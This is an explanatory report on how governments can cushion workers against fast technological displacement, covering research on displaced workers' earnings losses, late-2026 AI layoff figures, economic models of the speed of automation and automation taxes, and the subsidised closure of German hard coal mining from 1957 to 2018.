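# Can governments cushion workers against fast technological displacement? Evidence from coal and other declining industries

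## What losing a job to technology costs, and what governments can do about it

Technological displacement is the loss of jobs when a machine, a computer program or a cheaper rival takes over work that people were paid to do. Coal miners lost work this way to oil and gas, dockers lost it to the shipping container, and some clerks, designers and programmers may now be losing it to artificial intelligence (AI). A 45-year-old machinist, for example, might learn that the plant where she has worked for fifteen years will close. Before it closes, a government can pay to keep it open longer or to shrink its workforce through retirements. After she loses her job, the government can replace part of her pay while she is out of work, offer her a training course, or top up her wages if her next job pays less. Governments have tried all of these since the 1950s, some at great expense. It is less clear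 how often the help left workers better off and how often it only delayed the loss of their jobs.

### Who counts as displaced

Displacement is the involuntary loss of a job because the workplace closed, or the work moved or was automated, rather than because of the worker's conduct. *Worker Displacement* (2026), a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, counts people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. By that definition, 7.4 million Americans lost jobs from 2023 through 2025, including 3.3 million who had been with their employer for at least three years.

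The survey does not record whether technology caused a job loss. A clerk replaced by a chatbot and a clerk whose job was cut in a merger would both report that their position was abolished. That reason accounted for 44.4% of the job losses among the 3.3 million longer-serving workers. About two-thirds of these workers had jobs again in January 2026. Of those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier.

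### How much a displaced worker loses

Comparing a worker's pay before and after she loses her job understates her loss. If she is back at her old wage five years later, she has still missed five years of raises. Her earnings loss is the difference between what she earns and what she would have earned had the job lasted. Researchers cannot observe the second figure, so they estimate it from other people's earnings.

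*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) compares the earnings of displaced workers in Pennsylvania with those of workers who stayed with one employer through 1986. It uses quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986, taken from employers' tax reports, for a 5% sample of the state's employees. The study includes only people born between 1930 and 1959 who had at least six years with one employer by 1980. It counts them as displaced if they then left a firm whose workforce had dropped 30% or more below its 1970s peak. A firm cutting that deeply is probably not just dismissing its weaker staff, so later changes in pay can be more safely attributed to the layoff.

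The same three economists give an example in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993). Workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 earned $2,108 a year less in 1986 than they had averaged in 1974–79, in 1987 dollars. Over the same period, the annual pay of workers who kept their jobs rose by $3,095. The estimated loss is the sum of the two, $5,203 a year. Comparing only the displaced workers' own pay before and after would have missed more than half of it.

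Their full estimates pool everyone displaced between 1980 and 1986 in one equation:

earnings of worker *i* in quarter *t* = α*ᵢ* + γ*ₜ* + β*xᵢₜ* + Σ*ₖ* δ*ₖDᵏᵢₜ* + ε*ᵢₜ*

Here α covers the worker's permanent characteristics, γ the general level of pay in that quarter, and *x* the effects of age and sex, while ε is the unexplained remainder. *Dᵏ* equals 1 if the worker lost the job *k* quarters earlier (a negative *k* means the job loss is still to come), so δ*ₖ* is the average loss of pay *k* quarters after the layoff.

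Displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they lost their jobs, and temporary layoffs account for about half of the losses in that period. Earnings dropped steeply when the job ended, then recovered somewhat, but the gap stopped narrowing after the third year. Five years after losing their jobs, workers earned about $1,600 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to roughly 25% of their 1979 pay. If the gap lasted until age 65, it would total about $80,000 a worker in present value. At most a quarter of that loss came from unemployment, and the rest came from lower pay in later jobs.

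These workers were not typical of people who lose their jobs. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that workers with such long service made up about 18% of all Americans displaced in those years, and western Pennsylvania was in a slump with double-digit unemployment. In a working-paper version of the study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) found that the earnings of long-serving workers who left firms that were not shedding staff caught up within three to five years. However, the study may understate the losses, because its sample omits the roughly one in four leavers who never again had recorded earnings in the state. Including them would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points, though some had moved away or become self-employed.

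The 25% loss also depends on the comparison group. The stayers turned out to have secure jobs through 1986, whereas some of the displaced would have lost theirs a year or two later anyway. The estimate therefore measures the loss relative to keeping a lasting job. The loss would be smaller relative to a job that lasted three more years, which is what a subsidy to a failing plant may buy.

Later work also found losses, though somewhat smaller ones. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, followed workers in Washington State who lost jobs in the Great Recession of 2007–09. Five years later, these workers earned 16% less than a stably employed comparison group, mainly because their hourly wages had dropped when they lost their jobs and recovered slowly, and to a lesser extent because they worked fewer hours.

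Earnings losses differ greatly by age in some data and little in others. Jacobson and colleagues found similar long-run losses for workers born in the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s, but they excluded anyone near retirement. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a modelling paper on the speed of AI adoption, estimates from US survey data that displaced workers who find new jobs earn about 95% of their old weekly pay if they are younger, 92% if they are prime-age and 74% if they are older. These figures compare pay before and after displacement, so they leave out the raises workers would have received in their old jobs.

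Losing a job to technology seems to be worse than losing one for other reasons. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports on an analysis of individual records going back to 1979 by Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei. Workers who lost jobs to technology had slower real earnings growth than other displaced workers and a persistently higher risk of becoming unemployed again. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as the others.

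Losing a job can affect more than pay. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched the Pennsylvania earnings histories of male workers to national death records up to 2006 and found evidence of higher death rates among displaced workers.

### Why the loss lasts

Some of what a long-serving worker knows is useful only in the old job. Jacobson and colleagues tested this by looking at where displaced workers went next. In the fifth year after job loss, earnings were down 38% for manufacturing workers who had left manufacturing. They were still down 17% for those who had found work in the same narrow industry, so these workers had also lost something tied to their old employer. This may have been knowledge of that firm's machines and methods, a good match between worker and job, or pay the firm had promised for long service.

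Another possible explanation is that the old employer paid more than others would for the same work. Steel seems to fit this explanation, since the fifth-year loss was 40% in primary metals, a heavily unionised industry. But Lachowska and colleagues attribute only 17% of the Washington losses to workers losing such employer-specific premiums. Moving people to better-paying firms would therefore help, but most of the gap would remain.

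Losses also depend on the local economy. Jacobson and colleagues estimated a fifth-year loss of 34% for a worker displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, during the steel slump, and 19% for one displaced in a thriving Philadelphia in 1985. Hanson (2023), in *Local Labor Market Impacts of the Energy Transition*, reviews evidence that the movements of firms and workers that textbook economics expects to close such a gap are weak. Lower wages seldom attract new investment, and workers without degrees mostly stay. Places that lost factories to Chinese competition had lower employment and incomes for decades. A healthy local economy is only a partial remedy, since even a 19% loss is heavy.

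### Three families of tools

Retraining is meant to replace skills that have lost their value with ones that local employers will pay for. Income support is meant to cover part of workers' lost pay while they are unemployed, after they take a lower-paid job (wage insurance), or until they start drawing a pension. Phased adjustment is meant to spread job losses over enough years for retirements and ordinary job changes to absorb many of them. Governments usually do this by subsidising the industry or limiting how quickly employers may cut staff.

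Jacobson and colleagues calculated that closing an earnings gap of $6,000 a year for the Pennsylvania workers would take a training investment of about $50,000 per worker, assuming a return of 12% a year, which is high for education. That is roughly the cost of two years out of work and in full-time study. Typical American programmes of the time lasted a few months and cost a few thousand dollars.

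Unemployment pay stops when the new job starts, but most of the loss comes later. Paying it for longer may not help much. Among the Pennsylvanians who drew 26 weeks or more, over a third received benefits higher than their pay in the next job. The three economists warned that for people in that position, longer benefits might "simply postpone the inevitable". They preferred a subsidy covering part of the difference between the old wage and the new one, since a worker has to take a job to receive it.

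### Delaying and easing

A policy *delays* displacement if jobs disappear later than they would have without it. It *eases* displacement if the affected workers or places lose less than they would have without it, whenever the jobs disappear. A subsidy that keeps a mine open for ten years delays displacement, and it also eases it for a miner of 55 who can work until he draws his pension. A miner of 48 gets ten more years of wages, but if the subsidy then ends, he has to look for work at 58, when fewer people find it. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 73% of longer-serving displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had jobs again in January 2026, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64.

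Each test needs an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. For delay, that is an estimate of when the job would have disappeared anyway. An industry that shrinks slowly while receiving subsidies might have shrunk slowly without them, because its customers had long contracts or its rivals were slow to build capacity.

The effect of easing is hard to measure because no one can observe how the same workers would have fared without help, and raw comparisons can be badly misleading. Advance notice of dismissal, for example, is a mild way of giving workers more time. Among Americans whose plant or company closed or moved, 74% of those who had received written notice were back in work when surveyed, against 65% of those who had not. The difference is not statistically significant. Even if it were, notice might not be the cause, because employers that give it may be larger or better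 run, and their former staff might have found work sooner anyway.

The estimated loss can also depend on the comparison group. People displaced from finance, insurance and real estate had lost only 3.5% of their earlier pay by the fifth year when compared with all stable workers in Pennsylvania, but about 25% when compared with those who kept jobs in that same fast-growing industry.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

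US unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0%, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. But hiring had stalled, and payrolls fell by 6,000 when forecasters had expected them to grow by 90,000.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, in *Fortune*. Official U.S. figures show 21.2 million layoffs of all kinds in 2025, or nearly 1.8 million a month, slightly below the average for 2015–19, according to Gresser (2026), *U.S. layoffs are up for four consecutive years*. Layoffs attributed to AI have not risen steadily. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps its own tally, recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

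The 208,000 figure could be too low or too high. It omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It also depends on what companies choose to announce, and Brookings points out in a review of the research that a chief executive can take more pride in attributing layoffs to AI than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Goldman's own model put the net drag from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. The bank also estimates that construction tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the usual trend would imply, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers have the training to do them.

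Early evidence comes from Mei, who found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find new work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. An exposed job is one whose tasks AI could do, so these figures do not establish that AI caused the layoffs.

The sharpest dispute is about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and found no economy-wide displacement. But from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment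 in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Sceptics blame the wider economy. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, quoted in Fortune (2026), sees a market in which firms neither hire nor fire much, which is hard on anyone just starting out. Brookings cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. That is a fair reply on interest rates, but education is harder to rule out, because the shortfall between the most and least exposed fifths halves, from 18% to 9%, when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. Brynjolfsson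 and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

Whatever the underlying cause, the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. Dismissals and departures did not rise. A graduate whom no firm hires has not lost a job, so she is not displaced, and neither wage insurance nor a scheme for laid-off workers would cover her.

The calm may also be partly due to the business cycle. Goldman's Joseph Briggs, whose forecast Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs. If they do so again, many workers could lose their jobs at the same time, when other employers are least likely to be hiring.

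## Why the speed of displacement matters: economic models of gradual adjustment

The speed of displacement matters if one worker's job loss makes things harder for the others, or if the early years of a transition do harm that later gains cannot make up. Otherwise, 10,000 workers who will lose their jobs to a machine in any case are not obviously worse off losing them in one year than over ten. Each loses earnings either way, and a faster change brings everyone else the machine's benefits sooner. Economists' models of both possibilities show what would have to be true for slowing down to help, and roughly what it would cost. The models are much less reliable as forecasts, because nobody has measured some of the most important numbers.

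### The queue for new work

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, in *Too fast to adjust*, fixes the amount of work that AI will eventually take over and changes only the speed. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again at the end. If *a* is the share of eventual adoption reached so far, it grows at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = κ*a*(1 − *a*)

where κ sets the speed. If AI eventually takes over a share *i* of all work, the flow of newly displaced workers is *i*κ*a*(1 − *a*). This flow peaks at *i*κ/4, when adoption is half complete. Doubling κ doubles the peak but leaves the total number of displaced workers unchanged.

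In the main scenario, *i* is 35% and a tenth of the adoption has already happened, so 31.5% of the workforce has yet to be displaced. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level on the slow path (κ = 0.3) and 4.4 years on the fast one (κ = 1). By the formula above, displacement peaks at about 2.6% of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75% on the fast one. In a US labour force of roughly 170 million, that would be about 4.5 million or 15 million people a year. Even the slow path's peak is well above the roughly 2.5 million Americans displaced each year in 2023–25.

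These workers then need new jobs, and Levy Yeyati assumes that only so many can get them at once. Adjustment capacity, *Z*, is the largest number of people whom training places, counsellors and vacancies can move into new work in a year. The number who actually succeed is

*M* = *Z*(1 − e^(−ρ*U*/*Z*))

where *U* is the number still retraining or searching, and ρ is the rate at which they would succeed if there were no crowding. Records from the main federal training programme suggest a ρ of about 1.26 a year, or an average wait of nine or ten months. While the queue is short, nearly everyone moves at that pace. As it grows, *M* approaches *Z*, and each newcomer mostly adds to the wait. With capacity at 2.6% of the workforce a year, the formula gives these results:

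| Queue (% of workforce) | Placed in a year (% of workforce) | Average wait at that queue length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 years |
| 15 | 2.6 | 5.7 years |

Workers waiting in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for instance by claiming a disability benefit or retiring early, and they take it if it is worth more to them than staying. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because the wait is longer. It also means that the workers who do get through reach their new employers at around the same time, which temporarily lowers wages there. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% on the slow path and 26% on the fast path, or about 2.5% and 8% of the whole workforce.

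Only the second of these percentages is a prediction, because Levy Yeyati tuned the model so that the slow path would match the exit rate in a January 2024 survey of displaced workers. That rate ranged from 4% among those under 35 to 18% among those aged 55 to 67. The survey recorded workers' status at a single point in time, so some of those it counted as having left may since have gone back to work.

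The 26% also depends on how readily people stop looking for work when their prospects worsen. The evidence comes from American unemployment insurance in 2007–11, when ten more weeks of potential benefits lowered the monthly chance of leaving the labour force by about half a percentage point, from 9.3%. The model assumes that a quarter of this response reflects permanent exit. No one has observed a labour market absorbing 8.75% of its workforce in a year, so the estimate extrapolates far from a small observed response.

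Capacity is the weakest input. Levy Yeyati sets it equal to the slow path's peak flow and says he has no measurement of it. The main federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, less than 1% of the 4.5 million the scenario implies, although most people find new work without retraining. With half the capacity, 24% of displaced workers leave on the slow path and 45% on the fast one.

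### When speed pays for itself

Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large the eventual gain must be to cover the extra cost of the fast path. If only output counts, AI has to raise the level of labour productivity by a one-off 12.0%. Labour-force exit accounts for 8.1 percentage points of this, because people who leave stop producing, and time spent in the queue accounts for 3.8.

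The threshold for welfare is lower, at 7.2%, because people value time away from work. The model values that time at 58% of the earnings given up, a figure from an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of wages and hours. This reduces the loss due to exit from 8.1 points to 3.4, but not the loss due to the queue, because the model assigns no value to time spent retraining or looking for work.

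Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of the productivity gain: 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest reaches the welfare threshold, and none reaches the output threshold. However, the thresholds vary considerably. The welfare threshold is 3.8% if AI eventually takes over 25% of work and 9.9% if it takes over 45%, though the productivity gain would presumably also be larger in the second case.

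As capacity shrinks, the added harm from faster displacement first rises and then falls. The welfare threshold is 3.4% with twice the reference capacity, 9.0% with half of it and 7.6% with a sixth. With a sixth, the system can place at most 6.4% of the workforce over the 14.6 years of the slow path, while 28% of the workforce loses its jobs. Many people give up at either speed, so going faster adds less harm, though total losses are still higher than with ample capacity. A government with so little capacity would gain little by slowing adoption from four years to fifteen unless it also added much more capacity.

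Firms may also automate at the wrong moment, because an employer that doesn't bear the cost of a longer queue has no reason to wait for it to ease. One more worker displaced at the slow path's peak costs society about 2.5 years of average earnings. The worker's own loss accounts for 1.2 years of that, and the other 1.3 falls on people who now wait longer or give up. For a worker displaced five years later, the cost to others is about 0.5 years, partly because the queue has eased and partly because the model discounts later losses.

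This harm to others arises because the system's capacity is capped, and it would disappear if the system could serve any number of people at the same pace. Its size depends on the calibration.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation might be too fast even if retraining had unlimited capacity. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the fact that displaced workers' earnings usually recover in part. Workers who expect this recovery would like to borrow against it, but lenders are wary of people between jobs.

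Suppose she earns $30,000 now and expects $50,000 in three years. With the preferences the model assumes, she would give up about $1,800 of that later income for an extra $1,000 today. A firm that discounts at 2% a year treats $1,000 today as equal to about $1,060 in three years. It will automate even when this lowers incomes early on and raises them by only a little more later, which leaves her worse off.

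The argument holds only if workers change occupations slowly and have limited ability to borrow. If they could change occupations at once, any remaining loss would be permanent, so there would be no recovery to borrow against. Workers who could borrow freely could cover the years of low income themselves.

Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation while workers are moving does not depend on a preference for equality. It holds even when they weight people's welfare so that a lasting transfer from winners to losers counts as no gain. They also prove that if the government can both tax automation and influence how many workers change occupation, it can make the affected workers better off without making anyone else worse off. This is true in almost any version of their model economy in which borrowing limits bind. The reason for the tax disappears once workers have finished moving.

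A fuller model, fitted to the United States, starts in 1980, when routine occupations employed 56% of workers. The optimal policy lengthens the time automation takes to get halfway from 16 years to 22. It taxes automation investment at about 5% at first, rising to 6.5% over a decade and falling to roughly zero by year 25. Workers who began in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, because the government in this version cannot control job changes and so cannot compensate them. The overall gain is 0.20%.

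That gain is small. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put it at about 4% in an October 2022 draft. The published version differs in several ways, including a closer fit to how wages in routine jobs had moved over time. It still supports some slowing, but the estimated gain fell by a factor of twenty between versions, so it is not a firm basis for choosing a tax rate.

The claim that slowing automation helps even alongside generous social insurance also comes mainly from the draft. There, the government gives $10,000 to every worker in an automated occupation at the start of the transition. Under the welfare measure that ignores equality, the payment alone raises welfare by 0.3%, the automation tax alone by 3.8%, and the two together by 3.9%. The payment does little by this measure because workers receive it only once, while their income shortfall lasts for years. For a government that values equality,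 the payment raises welfare by 3.0%.

The published version includes unemployment benefits worth 40% of pay and a progressive income tax, and Beraja and Zorzi still find a case for slowing automation. They calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth $19,116 per worker to help as much as a tax on automation does. That is less than four months of average pay in the model, but the supplements would go to everyone who started in an automated occupation, most of whom would never be laid off, and would cost about $1.1 trillion in total. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose jobs to imports.

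Beraja and Zorzi accept that transfers large enough to free every affected worker from her borrowing limit would remove the efficiency case for slowing displacement. The argument against relying on social insurance is therefore a practical one, about how much such transfers would cost and whether they could reach the right workers.

AI could either strengthen or weaken their case. In their experiments, the gain from slowing automation is larger when wages in automated and other occupations diverge faster than they did historically. But they expect AI that processes language to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. Their model also has no layoffs. Firms cut wages in automated occupations and workers choose to leave, which is gentler than being dismissed.

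### A tax that fades away

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar policy through different reasoning. They take distribution into account by valuing an extra dollar more when it goes to someone who has less. The best tax on a new technology is higher when the technology lowers wages sharply, when the affected workers have become much poorer than others, and when few of them have found other work. Over time, most of them change jobs or retire, so the tax falls to zero.

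They apply the formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States after 1985. The model matches the wage records when workers leave disrupted jobs at only 2.7% a year. The best tax then starts between 7% and 16%, depending on how well households can save, borrow and share risk. In the most cautious case, it starts at 7% and falls to 2.5% by 2010. Without the tax, automation lowers the welfare of workers in disrupted jobs by 1–3% and raises everyone else's by 8%. The tax raises the welfare of workers in disrupted jobs by 2–4 points and lowers everyone else's by 1–2 points.

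If households can save, the best policy blocks automation almost completely for about five years and then lets it in gradually. People use the time to save and look for other work before their pay falls. Lehr and Restrepo point out that this policy is equivalent to announcing a technology and committing to introduce it later, so much of the benefit of delay may come from the warning.

Protection also gives workers less reason to leave. When Lehr and Restrepo account for this, the government has to phase the tax out sooner, and in some cases should later subsidise automation to discourage workers from staying.

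They run the same exercise on Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. Their optimal plan would have kept tariffs at a quarter of their original level ten years into the reform. To justify the actual speed, workers would have had to move out of protected industries at about 20% a year, but the estimated rate was 3%. The government had originally planned a gradual reform but sped it up, partly because it feared that opponents would stop a slow one halfway. The tax formula leaves out this risk because it assumes that a government can keep to its schedule for decades.

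Existing taxes and benefits make the best automation tax smaller and shorter-lived, but do not eliminate it. Lehr and Restrepo reason that income taxes and general benefits depend on income, so a worker whose job was automated gets the same treatment as one who chose to work less. A tax on the technology, by contrast, helps only people in the affected jobs. If a government could identify those people cheaply and pay them directly, it would have no reason to tax the technology.

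Taxing a technology is also different from slowing its improvement. A small tax stops only the automation that was barely worth doing, and it raises revenue the government can return. Slower progress makes all automation more expensive without raising any revenue. In the routine-jobs case, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that progress at half the speed would have lowered welfare by 0.42%, even with no automation tax in place.

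The tax rates do not carry over easily to AI. In the routine-jobs model, the technology's cost advantage grows by about 30% over 21 years, so a 10% tax cancels six or seven years of progress. If the cost of an AI system halved every year, the same tax would cancel about seven weeks of progress. To slow adoption noticeably, the government would have to set a far higher tax or limit adoption directly.

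### Layoffs and lost customers

Displaced workers also spend less, and some of the lost spending would have gone to other firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) build a model in which competing firms all foresee this and still automate too much.

In an example using the paper's illustrative figures and a wage of $100 per task, AI does the task for $30, so a firm saves $70 by automating it. The displaced worker recovers 30% of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, which leaves her $70 short. She would have spent half of that $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that automated bears $3.50 of the loss and its rivals bear the rest.

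In symbols, let *s* be the saving per task, ℓ the lost sales, *N* the number of firms and *k* a measure of how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Between the extremes of no automation and full automation, each firm automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. Firms acting together would choose (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The difference is

ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

A monopolist does not automate too much, because it bears the whole loss from automating. Two firms automate 1.5 times as much as they jointly should, and a very large number of firms automate twice as much. Foresight does not prevent this, since each firm does best by automating regardless of what its rivals do. The excess automation lowers owners' profits too.

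Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task corrects this fully. In the example, the tax with ten firms would be $31.50 per task, roughly doubling the cost of using AI. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits changes a firm's decision. Retraining narrows the gap if it gets people back into paid work. Replacing a generous share of lost pay should also narrow it. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their pay instead of 30%, the lost sales would fall from $35 to $10.

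These results are derived from assumptions, with parameters chosen for illustration. The basic model has one industry with fixed wages, and business owners spend nothing on its products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the gap persists. Even so, sales lost to one industry need not be lost to the whole economy, since owners may spend or invest their extra profits elsewhere and central banks can cut interest rates when demand is weak. The model also assumes that all firms choose once and at the same time, so it cannot be used to determine whether they should automate over five years or fifteen.

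### The case for a small tax, or none

Costinot and Werning favor much less intervention in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. They study how a government that dislikes inequality should tax robots when it can also tax incomes. According to MIT's account of the study, *Should we tax robots?*, the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, given current American income taxes. Werning says they had thought the tax could turn out to be large, but "for now, we find a tax in the one-digit range".

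Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax on robots may shrink as automation spreads and inequality grows. The tax depends on how much one more dollar's worth of robots changes the distribution of wages, and that effect can weaken as robots become common, even while the wage gap keeps widening. In their model, technological progress is always welcome, even when the government has only crude tools for sharing the gains.

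Much of the disagreement with the gradualists arises because the studies address different questions. Costinot and Werning study lasting inequality between people with different skills, and their model leaves out the slow, painful period when workers change jobs. Lehr and Restrepo start with identical workers and look only at that period. A government could consistently accept both results by setting a tax of 5–10% in the early years and lowering it to 1–4% later. Both studies calibrate their taxes to robots, routine office and factory work, or trade, not to AI.

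The stronger objection to slowing down is the output lost by waiting. On the slow path in *Too fast to adjust*, the economy reaches each stage of adoption later, and by the model's curve the total loss equals about six years of the full productivity gain. If AI eventually raises productivity by 4.1%, the economy loses about a quarter of one year's national output, before discounting. With a gain of 9.4%, it loses more than half a year's output. If AI raises productivity far more than these estimates, the lost output would grow in proportion, but the harm to displaced workers would not necessarily grow with it.

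### How much of this anyone has observed

The best-documented part of these models is that workers are slow to change occupations. Lehr and Restrepo rely on two sets of American data. In the first, workers who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16% slower wage growth by 2007 than similar people in other occupations. In the second, the average worker in industries exposed to Chinese imports lost a total of half a year's earnings between 1992 and 2007, compared with unexposed workers. If people could change occupations easily, neither loss would have been so large or lasted so long.

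There is also some evidence that helping one jobseeker can hurt another. Levy Yeyati cites an experiment by Crépon and colleagues in which people who received job-search assistance took jobs that others would have had. The experiment concerns competition for vacancies, however, rather than a shortage of training places.

The effect of speed itself is almost untested. Each set of wage records follows one wave of automation or imports at the pace it happened, so the effects of a slower or faster wave are estimated with models. No one has yet measured how quickly a retraining system slows down as it fills, or how fast a government can expand it.

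## German hard coal, 1957–2018: sixty years of subsidised closure

Germany took 61 years to close its hard coal mines. About 600,000 people worked in them in 1957 and about 4,100 in 2018, the year the last one shut. Governments subsidised the industry for almost all of that time, from 2007 under a law that fixed the closing date. Few governments have spent so long slowing the loss of one industry's jobs. But Germany is a single case, and nobody knows how its miners and towns would have fared if the mines had closed in half the time.

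Hard coal is the black coal that German miners dug from deep shafts. Most of it came from the Ruhr, a cluster of industrial cities with more than five million inhabitants in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. A smaller field lay in the Saarland, on the French border. Germany still digs lignite, a softer brown coal, from open pits.

### Half the jobs went in the first decade

After the Second World War, the West German government kept coal cheap to speed up rebuilding. In 1956 the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union, forced it to stop controlling the price. Then the Suez Crisis ended and cheap imported oil flooded the market (Furnaro, Herpich et al., 2021, *German Just Transition*). By 1964 German coal cost more than imported coal, and it never became competitive again.

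The table combines figures from Furnaro and colleagues with one for 1977 from Brauers, Herpich and colleagues (2018), in *Coal transition in Germany*.

| Year | Workers | Output (million tonnes) | Average jobs lost per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 600,000 | 150 | – |
| 1967 | 287,000 | 112 | 31,300 |
| 1977 | 190,000 | – | 9,700 |
| 2007 | 33,000 | 21 | 5,200 |
| 2018 | 4,125 | 2.6 | 2,600 |

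Estimates of the starting workforce vary. *Lessons from six decades of hard coal production phase-out in Germany* (Climate Policy, 2020) gives 750,000 direct jobs in 1957, while Arora and Schroeder (2022), in *How to avoid unjust energy transitions*, count 473,600 in the Ruhr alone. On either figure, more than half of the jobs the industry would lose had gone by 1967, ten years into the closure.

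Miners got through that decade mainly because other employers wanted to hire them. During West Germany's post-war boom, the steel and metal industries, often in the same towns, took on men from the pits. The coal crisis did not raise unemployment in the Ruhr until the mid-1960s. In the queue model's terms, adjustment capacity was high, so even 31,000 departures a year did not produce a long queue.

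The government also offered short-term jobs to 16,000 miners and early retirement to others, and it paid for job-search assistance, cash benefits and retraining, partly out of a tax on imported oil. It made up some of the pay miners lost when pits stood idle for lack of orders. From 1960, miners who lost their jobs could receive a wage subsidy for two years, travel costs, help with rent, and an allowance for keeping a second household if the new job was far away.

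The boom ended while coal was still declining. Steel went into crisis in the late 1960s, and the Ruhr lost 80% of its steel jobs between 1960 and 2001, according to *Germany*, a World Resources Institute case study. A miner who left the pits in 1975 had far fewer jobs to move to than one who left in 1960.

### One company and a guaranteed market

From 1963 the government paid mining companies a premium for giving up capacity. At the end of the decade 25 of them merged into Ruhrkohle AG, later RAG. The merger mattered for the workforce because a company with dozens of pits can move miners to another pit when one closes, instead of dismissing them as a company with only one pit must.

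RAG signed long-term contracts with steelworks and power stations. The buyers paid only the world price, and public money covered the rest of the cost, as Frondel, Kambeck and Schmidt (2006) explain in *Eine Streitschrift zu den Argumentationslinien des Gesamtverbandes des deutschen Steinkohlenbergbaus*, a polemic against the coal association's arguments. From the early 1990s, German coal cost roughly three times as much as imported coal, so if a tonne cost €150 to mine, the buyer paid about €50 and the public about €100.

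Geology largely explained the gap. Open-cast mines overseas produced up to 16,000 tonnes per worker a year, while European mines produced at most 5% of that. No plausible improvement in German mining could have closed the gap, and the world price of coal stayed well below German costs even after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

The subsidies grew as the workforce shrank. They averaged about €375 million a year in 1959–68 and nearly €5.5 billion a year in 1989–98, peaking at €6.7 billion in 1996. From 1974 to 1996, a levy on electricity bills called the *Kohlepfennig* ("coal penny") provided much of the money.

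The long decline of German hard coal was less deliberate than it looks in hindsight. For most of this period, governments protected the industry even as it shrank, because they wanted a domestic source of energy, and many politicians expected coal to recover. Phased closure became the plan only in 2007.

### New industries and missing land

North Rhine-Westphalia began its first programme for the Ruhr, the Development Program Ruhr, in 1968, after the steel crisis. By 1971 it had spent DM17 billion (€8.7 billion) on roads, education, and grants and loans to attract employers. A large part of the money went to coal and steel companies. According to Furnaro and colleagues, studies disagree about the results: some credit the programme with starting the region's transformation through better schools and transport, while others attribute the good years of the early 1970s to the business cycle.

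New employers also had trouble finding sites. The coal and steel companies owned much of the usable land and refused to sell it, even where it was empty, because they feared newcomers would hire away their skilled workers. Germans call this the *Bodensperre*, or ground lock. Some firms settled outside the Ruhr as a result.

Later programmes aimed to get around the problem. The Action Program Ruhr (1980–84) set up a property fund, which later helped convert old industrial sites. By 1986 the Ruhr had also received DM5.8 billion (€3 billion) from the national fund for weak regions. A further programme in 1987 put more weight on technology and included consultations with mayors, unions, universities and chambers of commerce about what their areas needed.

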